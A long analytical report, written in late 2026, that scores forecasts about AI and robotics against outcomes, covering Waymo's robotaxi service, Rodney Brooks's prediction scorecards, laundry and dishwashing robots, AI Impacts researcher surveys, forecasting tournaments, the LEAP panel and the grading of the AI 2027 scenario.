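### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest American robotaxi service. It operates in 15 US cities by one count (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) and 13 operating areas by another (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in Denver (reported in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The service is still growing quickly. In October,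 it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five cities in about a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo reports that across 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. These are the company's own numbers, but Quartz (2026) notes that earlier research behind them was peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the crash data. That is still too few miles to show whether the cars kill fewer people, because American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three in 270 million.

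The comparison is also incomplete because Waymo's human benchmarks are for surface streets, and its cars have had the most trouble on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo from every freeway in the state from 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). It had also stopped them in May for the same reason and issued a software recall for 3,871 vehicles, but the repair evidently didn't work.

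Rare events that affect many cars at once are another weakness. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but many stopped to request confirmation from a remote employee. There weren't enough employees to answer, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. The cars are also largely untested in snow. Waymo opened its Denver service to the public in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), so this will be the service's first winter open to the public.

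Brooks doesn't consider these cars really driverless because remote employees can tell a stuck car where to go, though they don't steer it. He wrote in January that people believed this happened every few miles. Newer data suggest it is much rarer. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote help in 33.3 million miles of California driving from July to September, or one every 206 miles. That count may leave out advice given to a moving car. Even so, one employee could look after many cars instead of driving just one.

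### Three dates for one achievement

A scorer could reasonably say that the driverless car arrived in any of three years:

- **Demonstration, October 2015.** A blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone in a Google car on ordinary streets in Austin, Texas.
- **Reliable operation, February 2023.** Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles with nobody behind the wheel, which included two collisions serious enough to report to the police.
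- **Wide deployment, July 2026.** Waymo described its network as covering more than ten cities.

The choice changes the error factors greatly. The table counts the achievement regardless of which company made it, and treats a date given only as a year as December of that year. It includes the accident-avoiding car from Reddy's 1988 list, again treating the list's thirty-year horizon as a forecast.

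| Forecast | Demonstration | Reliable operation | Wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy, 1988: by 2018 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Brin, 2012: within 5 years | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Urmson, 2015: 4.5 years | 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Musk, 2015: 2 years | already done | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Ford, 2016: by 2021 | already done | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| General Motors, 2017: by 2019 | already done | 2.5 | 4.1 |

Brin's prediction best fits Waymo's opening of a driverless service to the public in a suburb of Phoenix in October 2020, which took 1.6 times as long as he predicted. He was too pessimistic if a demonstration counts, and too optimistic by a factor of almost three if the service has to operate in ten cities.

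The table makes some of the companies look more successful than they were. Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022, and General Motors disbanded its own, Cruise, in December 2024, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with permits to test cars with a driver on board, down from a high of 58. Waymo's 2018 forecast remains unmet, with a factor of at least 1.8. The company now provides a little over half a million passenger trips a week, about 7% of the million a day it planned for. Nobody sells a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, which is what many people took these forecasts to mean.

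Extending the trend, which worked fairly well for chess and Go, failed here too. Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* suggested that at that rate they would probably reach a million by early 2026, but by November weekly rides had only about doubled. Unlike software, which people can simply download, a taxi service has to buy cars, map streets and get permits in every new city.

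### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review them every year until 2050. He has spent decades building robots, and a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he is certainly an insider on household robots. He also now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him some interest in doubting humanoid ones. His review of summer 2026, Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, lists all the dates. These are some of the main ones:

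| Prediction | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | not before 2025 | right |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest | not before 2028 | very probably right |
| A taxi service in one major city with free choice of stops | not before 2032 | Waymo, in 2024 |
| A "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | right: language models, 2023 |
| A lab robot that can get around almost any US home | not before 2026 | right |
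| A lab robot that carries a parcel from van to hallway | not before 2025 | right |
| A robot that gives old people several kinds of physical help | not before 2028 | very probably right |

Brooks's record is excellent compared with the car executives', but the format of his predictions makes it look better than it is. Most of his dates are "not before" dates, which slow progress can never refute. Someone who had written "not before 2100" for every item would have done even better. Brooks is aware of this, and says his predictions were on the whole a little too optimistic, since several of these robots are still far off.

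His clearest miss is the city taxi service. By his own account, a service that looked and felt like the real thing arrived eight years earlier than he predicted, an error factor of less than 0.5. He doesn't fully concede the miss, because the service uses remote employees and the cars don't always stop exactly where he wants. For the 50-city prediction, he relaxed the definition to allow remote help. That prediction had less room for error than he thought. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026 and didn't believe it could then quintuple in a year. It had 15 cities in November, so it would need to grow a little more than threefold, which is still unlikely.

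Anyone scoring Brooks's predictions should check the original text, because his scorecards give different dates for the same item. The 2021 edition gives "not before 2022" for a first, restricted taxi service, and the 2026 edition gives 2021, although Brooks says he hasn't changed the wording.

His record on language models is mixed. He correctly predicted when the next big thing would arrive and that someone would already have published its key idea, but he admits that he had no idea what it would be. In January 2021 he listed GPT-3, the language model whose successors became ChatGPT, among the year's "overhyped stupidities". Three years later he warned that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Instead, AI advanced to the Riemann hypothesis in under three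 years.

In January 2026 Brooks still described these models as machines for producing something that sounds like an answer. He expected the real progress to come from building mechanisms to constrain them. That prediction was half right. The Lean checker behind the Riemann proof is such a mechanism, but it only rejects bad proofs, and the model still had to help find a good one.

### Laundry and dishes

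The AI researchers who answered the 2016 survey gave a median estimate of 5.5 years, or around the end of 2021, for a robot to be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, had already folded 50 towels out of 50, but it took about 25 minutes per towel. In October 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking crumpled clothes out of a dryer and folding them on a table, which was far more impressive but still slower than a shop employee.

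At the start of 2026 Brooks called the grasping in humanoid robot companies' videos "painfully slow", and noted that every plan to put the robots in customers' homes relied on remote human operators. He also quoted Kaan Dogrusoz, whose company Weave Robotics makes a laundry-folding robot, as saying that these machines "are not yet well defined products". If the task was still unsolved at that point, its error factor is at least 1.7, or 1.5 if the 2024 demonstration is accepted. Either way, the researchers underestimated the task's difficulty, although in the same survey they badly overestimated the difficulty of mathematics.

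At the January 2017 panel, the other task someone named was unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, which they were confident no robot would manage within two years. The prediction held easily. In January 2026 the company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot unloading and refilling a dishwasher by itself in about four minutes. As with the cars, one successful run shows little about reliability. If a family puts away fifty items a day, a robot that breaks one in a hundred would break something every other day. In summer 2026 Brooks complained that the "homes" in such videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people, and that no laboratory had shown a robot coping with the steps and clutter of a real home.

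### Moravec's observation

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or board games, but that it was very hard to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills are highly refined and people use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people aren't very good at it and find it hard. How difficult a task is for people is therefore a poor guide to how difficult it is for machines.

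The two tasks from the 2017 panel are useful to compare because both were named as unimpressive things that machines couldn't yet do. Programs were solving Winograd schemas within two and a half years. Nearly ten years on, nobody has shown a robot that can reliably handle the dishes in an unfamiliar home. Brooks illustrates the same gap with things children can do. A four-year-old can open an unfamiliar door and close it safely, and a nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's job if the parcels were lighter.

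But machines can now do many things that people find easy, such as working out what a pronoun refers to and describing photographs. Driving is mostly seeing and reacting, and Waymo's cars now do it with fewer injuries than human drivers on the streets where they operate. The observation is also persuasive partly because people remember the examples that fit it, such as chess and dishwashers, and forget tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as reading printed numbers, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's wars.

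The amount of available training data explains some of these exceptions better than evolution does. People have written an enormous amount of text, and cars can record every mile they drive, but hardly anyone has recorded what a hand feels as it picks up a wet glass. Brooks thinks robot companies are making this worse by collecting the wrong data and training robots like video game characters, without the forces and momentum of real bodies. If he is wrong and touch turns out to be easy to record, progress on housework could follow progress on language fairly quickly.

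Household robots also have more to control than cars. A car has three controls (steering, power and brakes), while a humanoid robot has around 80 joints by Brooks's count. Housework consists almost entirely of touching things, which a car spends most of its time avoiding. Brooks predicts that after 2036 the dexterity of robots in real use will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands.

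## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments scored against events

Surveys and tournaments mostly avoid the bias towards famous misses because their organisers fix the questions in advance, ask many people, and can later score every item.

### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts and several colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). The survey asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, which ranged from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each task received answers from at least 24 people.

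Some respondents gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within a fixed number of years. The two forms produced different forecasts, though they should agree. The median respondent asked for a date gave AI a 50% chance of composing a US Top 40 song within ten years, while the median answer from those asked for the chance within ten years was 27.5%, as Levermore notes.

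The forecast date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes two steps that require judgement, fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and then merging the curves. For the bestseller, the plain median of the dates given in the 2016 survey is 2046. Grace and colleagues merged the curves and got 2049, and the method in *Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2059. For a good high-school history essay, the plain median is 2023, which turned out to be the right year, while the merged curves give 2026. The scores below use plain medians, which include only the people who gave dates.

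### Levermore's score

Levermore scored the 32 tasks in February 2023. A task counted as feasible if a top lab could do it within a year, so he used only the researchers' forecasts for the first five and a half of the six and a half years since the survey. For each task, he took the highest probability they had given for any date in that period. They gave robots a 10% chance of doing laundry within two years, 50% within five and a half and 90% within ten, so he counted the forecast as 50%. No robot could do it, so the Brier score was 0.25. The researchers gave AI a 10% chance of turning a short video into a realistic one from another angle within five years, and 50% within ten. He counted that forecast as 10%, and because AI could already do it, the score was 0.81.

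He then tested whether the researchers would have done better by expecting everything sooner or later:

| Version of the forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every wait 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| Every wait 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

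(His summary gives 0.26, not 0.27, for the waits that are 1.5 times as long.) By his count, AI had done ten of the tasks, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' probabilities. The researchers therefore showed no general tendency to expect progress too early or too late, and they seem to have had some idea which tasks would come first.

The researchers' score of 0.21 was only slightly better than the 0.22 a forecaster would have got by giving every task a 28% chance (nine out of 32). Levermore's comparison score of 0.31 came from a single random shuffle. Under his rounding rules, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so using 0.31 overstates how much the researchers knew about the order.

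But the rounding also makes the researchers look worse than they were. About 70% of their total penalty comes from six tasks that AI had done by 2023 and to which they had given a 50% chance within ten years. That forecast implies a fair chance of success within five and a half years, probably well above the 10% that Levermore counted.

### Which of the dates came true

The median researcher gave each of the 32 tasks a date by which AI had an even chance of doing it, and 28 of those dates had passed by mid-2026. If the dates were neither too early nor too late overall, AI should have done about half of those 28 tasks on time.

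The writer Scott Alexander graded the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. The table combines his rulings with Levermore's and uses later evidence for translation and laundry. "Not by 2023" means neither thought AI had done the task yet.

| Task | Even odds by | Done | Verdict | Ruling from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | on time | Levermore, Alexander |
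| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | about the end of 2020 | 2021 | about on time | Levermore, Alexander |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | on time | Alexander |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2020 | early | *Forecasting AI Progress* |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2021 | early | Levermore, Alexander |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2021 | early | Levermore, Alexander |
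| Transcribe speech as well as people do | 2026 | 2022 | early | Levermore, Alexander |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 | early | Levermore, Alexander |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2022 | early | Levermore, Alexander |
| Explain its own moves in games | 2026 | 2022 | early | Levermore, Alexander |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2021 | 2022 | late | Levermore, Alexander |
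| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2022 | late | Levermore, Alexander |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | by 2025 | late | Alexander, then the 2025 WMT ratings |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | not by 2023 | late | Levermore, Alexander |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2021 | not by 2023 | late | Levermore, Alexander |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 2021 | not by 2023 | late | Levermore, Alexander |
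| Fold laundry like a shop employee | about the end of 2021 | not by early 2026 | late | Levermore, Alexander, then Brooks |
| Handle phone banking as well as people do | 2022 | not by 2023 | late | Levermore, Alexander |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture of it | 2024 | not by 2023 | unsettled | Levermore, Alexander |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice games than they have had | about the end of 2024 | not by 2023 | unsettled | Levermore, Alexander |
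| Learn to translate speech from subtitled films | 2026 | not by 2023 | unsettled | Levermore, Alexander |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | not by 2023 | unsettled | Levermore, Alexander |
| Play any new computer game like a novice within ten minutes | 2026 | not by 2023 | unsettled | Levermore, Alexander |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km as a two-legged robot | 2026 | not by 2023 | unsettled | Levermore, Alexander |
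| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | not by 2023 | unsettled | Levermore, Alexander |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 2026 | not by 2023 | unsettled | Levermore, Alexander |
| Produce a convincing new song by a given artist | 2026 | not by 2023 | unsettled | Levermore, Alexander |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 2026 | not by 2023 | unsettled | Levermore, Alexander |

Of the 28 tasks, ten were done early or about on time, and eight were late. The other ten are unsettled because their forecast dates fell after both men had finished grading. The final number done in time must therefore be between 10 and 20, a range that includes the 14 expected from unbiased forecasts.

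Some of the rulings are debatable. *Forecasting AI Progress* counts the milestone for all Atari games as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57, but Levermore and Alexander both ruled that nobody had met it. AI may have reached the translation milestone only a few months after the predicted date.

Researchers' forecasts were worst for the tasks they thought were closest. They gave eleven tasks even odds of being achieved within seven years, and eight of these were late and none was clearly early. All the clearly early tasks were ones they had expected to take ten years. Part of this pattern comes from grading the tasks in 2023, when a ten-year task could be early but not yet late, but that doesn't explain the eight late ones. The researchers were too optimistic about games and laundry, and too pessimistic about writing code and answering questions. Levermore also noticed that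 AI had progressed faster than they expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

The remaining four tasks have dates between 2036 and 2066. They include the two mathematics tasks. AI has done one of these decades early, and arguably the other too.

### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022 with the same wording. Alexander, who compared the two rounds, had been impressed by the 2016 answers because the researchers' predicted dates were too early for six tasks and too late for six, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. The 2022 answers were far worse. By June 2023, AI had done nine of the tasks, all earlier than the researchers expected. They had given eight of these less than a 10% chance of happening by then.

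AI had already done three of the nine tasks when the survey opened. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median answer for when AI would win the World Series of Poker was 2027. The researchers also expected AI to take until 2025 to group unfamiliar objects and write simple Python, though it had done both in 2021. The organisers had left finished tasks on the list so that it would match the first list.

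Respondents who saw a task that AI had already done may have assumed that it must still be unsolved and that they had misunderstood the question. Alexander checked this with five tasks that ChatGPT did about three months after the survey closed. No AI had done these while the survey was open, so they couldn't have caused this confusion. The median forecasts for them were still between four and ten years, which makes their error factors less than 0.1.

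The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would do the tasks. The correlation between how soon they expected AI to do a task and how soon it did was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. As in 2016, they expected AI to solve Angry Birds first, but it still had not done so in 2023.

No task could have been late by June 2023, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so the count of nine early and none late is less one-sided than it sounds. The number of tasks done very early is more convincing evidence. If researchers give each of 32 tasks at most a 10% chance of being done within a year, they should expect at most about three to be done in that time, but at least eight were. The true total may be higher, because Alexander counts speech transcription and filming from a new angle as done in his table for 2016 but not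 in his table for 2022.

### A constant distance from the present

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents chose a wait that sounded about right for the task's difficulty instead of really forecasting a date. They gave roughly three years for something that sounded easy, five to ten for something in between and fifty for something very hard. He compares this with Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about thirty years away. If people answer this way, their dates can be right in one survey and badly wrong in the next even if they haven't become worse forecasters. If an event happens in 2023, people who always say "six years" will be one year early in a 2016 survey and five years late in a 2022 survey.

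The many round numbers in the first survey fit this. The median predicted wait was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, including assembling Lego, winning a footrace and answering questions that have no settled answer.

Alexander tested the idea by comparing the dates that each survey gave for the same task. People who forecast a date should give the same one six years later unless they have learned something, while people who forecast a constant wait should give a date six years later. The median date moved by three years, halfway between the two. (The mean moved by only about one, because the dates for two mathematical tasks and the bestseller came forward by between 14 and 29 years.)

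This test has a weakness, because even a careful forecaster who had expected a machine to win at StarCraft by 2021 would have been right to choose a later date after seeing in 2022 that none had. Tasks that AI had just done or was about to do provide better evidence. The forecast date for poker became eight years later although AI had already won, and the date for answering questions that have no settled answer became six years later only months before ChatGPT was released.

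Later surveys give the idea mixed support. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on surveys from 2022 (738 respondents) and October 2023 (2,778 respondents). If respondents had kept predicting the same wait, the dates would have moved 1.2 years later over the fourteen months between the surveys. Instead they moved 1.0 years earlier on average, with 21 of the 32 dates moving earlier. The Decoder reports that the date for AI writing a bestseller moved from about 2038 to about 2030. ChatGPT had come out between the surveys, so researchers do change their answers when something surprises them. Even so, 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016 still had later dates in the newer surveys.

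An earlier follow-up, the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the opposite. It gave earlier dates than the 2016 survey for 13 of 18 tasks, even though it set a harder standard by asking when somebody would publicly achieve a task rather than when it would be feasible. Its date for Atari was still far too late. Respondents gave even odds of success by 2024, and DeepMind published Agent57 five or six months after the survey. The study did find that the 2016 forecasts were about right on the total number of successes. They implied about four by the start of 2022, with a plausible range from one to seven, and by the study's count there were two.

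Forecasts for solving a famous unsolved mathematics problem are the clearest case of a constant wait since then. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years, or until about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The next survey, in December 2024, gave about 2054. It had 1,580 participants, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI progressed rapidly between the two surveys, but the forecast date moved about four years later, more than a constant wait would have produced. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came less than two years after the second survey.

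### The 2022 tournament

The surveys took a few minutes and offered no reward for accuracy. Tournaments require more thought, and some participants are good forecasters rather than AI specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast the answers to 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to persuade each other. By 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers.

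Four of the outcomes were about AI. Three were scores on tests that researchers use to compare language models, and the fourth was a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
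| Score on MATH, competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results were higher than either group thought likely, and the superforecasters were further off each time. But these misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because the same improvement in language models produced all four results.

The forecasters expected far too much from green technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. The median expert predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but they removed about 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50.

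Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both were much better than members of the public. Yet the typical individual in either group did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend. The institute found no link between how accurate people were on these questions and how much danger they expected from AI or any other source by 2100.

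AI may be harder to forecast than most subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site Metaculus, including 56 about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a formula based only on how often something has happened before. The site's forecasts clearly beat the formula in both cases, by 1.25 points overall and by 0.88 on AI. The smaller advantage on AI could simply mean that Metaculus asks harder questions about it.

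### The LEAP panel

The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month. Repeated questions let the institute check forecasts within months and see whether respondents change their minds.

In late 2025 LEAP asked experts about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

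A reader objected that this test had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the field as a whole had advanced by two problems. That is a good reason not to read too much into the size of the jump, but the experts' forecast for 2026 was still too low, at about two problems out of 15. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above the panel's average.

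LEAP's spring 2026 round included a question about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI on long tasks. METR estimates the longest software task that a model can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open and more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

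The panel's views have changed only slightly over time. In both its first and eighth rounds, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Over about nine months, experts who answered both times raised their average from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of those who answered twice changed their answer by at most one level.

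Some of LEAP's questions are easy to misread. One asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the experts' average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability. The institute corrected the mistake after a critic who writes as titotal pointed it out, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The two meanings can differ greatly, because someone who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 25% while seeing almost no chance that most of the panel will.

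### Todd's scores

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts from several groups with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Todd estimated that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long.

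He applied the same test to his own predictions. In an article he wrote in March 2025, about three predictions were on track and three or four were too slow. Three of his formal forecasts for LEAP were within his stated range, and the other two were much too slow. Only his revenue forecast may have been too high. He expected leading AI companies to be earning at a rate of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

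Forecasters also did well on some questions about the wider economy. Todd and most others expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he says it hasn't had one. The underestimates are mostly about what AI can do and how much people pay for it, so they don't show that forecasters underestimate everything about AI.

### Forecasts that were right or too fast

A survey for 2025 had much better results. The website AI Digest asked people how well AI would do on five tests by the end of the year, and 421 answered. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

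| Test | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, one was somewhat too high and two were too low. A new OpenAI model, o3, raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to 71.7% around the time people were answering, so those forecasts were easier than the table suggests. Still, the FrontierMath score's rise from 24% to 40% in a year was a large change to predict correctly.

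AI Digest found most of these forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. Those who expected this later predicted the test results about as well, so enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the good forecasts. The short forecasting period and recent scores to extrapolate from probably helped.

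The forecasters were less accurate when they had no trend to extrapolate. They gave OpenAI a 60% chance of raising its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting on its own and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, so the forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined revenue of $16 billion a year, but the total was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains some of the error, but revenue also grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many people were assuming two- or threefold growth. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, but only about 0.6% did.

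The best-known forecast to predict faster progress than has occurred is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues included many specific numbers so that they could check them later. Scott Alexander, who graded the surveys, is a co-author.

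In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an error factor of about 1.5. By July, new data had raised the estimate to about 75%, a factor of about 1.3. The February figure weights each category of prediction equally, and averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75% from the same February data. Todd puts the overall pace at 70% to 90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he checked.

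The authors graded their own forecasts, but they did report large misses. They predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. They also overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research at the start of the forecast period. Progress on METR's measure of task length was slightly faster than their model implied, but only about two thirds as fast as their published graph showed, because the graph contained an error.

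Kokotajlo and colleagues called 2027 their single most likely year, but their median dates were later, so it would also be unfair to treat 2027 as the date they expected. A scenario built around the most likely year will show events happening earlier than the median forecast if its authors think long delays are more plausible than equally large speedups. Even so, AI 2027 underestimated how much money AI companies would make. It projected that the largest would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

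## How often insiders were wrong, by how much and in which direction

The forecasts about chess, Go, photographs, proteins, translation, mathematics and robots survive because somebody happened to record or repeat them, whereas everyone in a survey is asked the same questions. So counting these forecasts can't give a reliable error rate, but it can show whether experts usually err in the same direction and what the exceptions have in common.

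The table has 35 forecasts from 24 people, companies and groups of respondents. It includes forecasts that imply a date for a particular achievement, provided the achievement has happened or the date has passed. It leaves out claims that something would not happen before a certain year, because they give no expected wait. These include Levy's and Tromp's bets, which were correct, and Kasparov's claim about grandmasters, which was wrong. The table also omits two of Reddy's challenges, the translating telephone and the textbook-reading machine, because they have no agreed date of success.

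Waits are in years. Where several end dates are possible, the table uses the 1997 match for chess, the Lee Sedol match for Go, the unit distance result for mathematical discoveries and Waymo's first million driverless miles for cars. "Recalled" marks a forecast that its maker described only after the event. The last column gives a judgement on whether the solution showed what people had said it would.

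| Task | Forecaster | Year made | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Error factor | Meaning as expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Simon and Newell | 1957 | 10 | 39.5 | 3.9 | no |
| Beat Levy at chess | McCarthy | 1968 | 10 | 21 | 2.1 | no claim |
| Chess rating of 2400 | Edwards | 1985 | about 5.5 | about 4.5 | 0.8 | no claim |
| Chess champion | Levy's graph | 1986 | 8 | 11 | 1.4 | no |
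| Chess champion | Reddy | 1988 | 30 | 9 | 0.3 | no |
| Chess champion | Hsu | 1989 | 5 | 8 | 1.6 | no |
| Chess champion | Median of 43 | 1989 | 11 | 8 | 0.7 | no |
| Chess champion | Levy | 1989 | 25 | 8 | 0.3 | no |
| Chess champion | Edwards | about 1989 | 6 | 7.4 | 1.2 | no |
| Chess champion | Adams | 1990 | 4 | 7 | 1.8 | no |
| Chess champion | Hyatt | 1993 | 17–27 | 4 | 0.2 | no |
| Go champion | Hut | 1997 | 100 or more | 19 | 0.2 at most | partly |
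| Beat Tromp at Go | Cook | 1997 | 13 | 14 | 1.1 | no claim |
| Go champion | Hsu | 2007 | 10 | 8.4 | 0.8 | partly |
| Go champion | Coulom | 2014 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.2 | partly |
| Describe a photograph | Li, recalled | 2005 | 50 (a lifetime) | 10 | 0.2 | no |
| Protein shapes, score of 85 | AlQuraishi | 2018 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | yes |
| Protein shapes, most above 90 | AlQuraishi, recalled | 2018 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | yes |
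| Useful translation, several languages | Dostert | 1954 | 5 | about 31 | about 6 | no |
| Approach qualified translators | Bar-Hillel | 1962 | never | 56 | 0 | partly |
| Important new theorem | Simon and Newell | 1957 | 10 | 68.5 | 6.9 | partly |
| Mathematical discovery | Reddy | 1988 | 30 | 38 | 1.3 | partly |
| Match the best in the Putnam | AI researchers | 2016 | 35 | 10 at most | 0.3 at most | partly |
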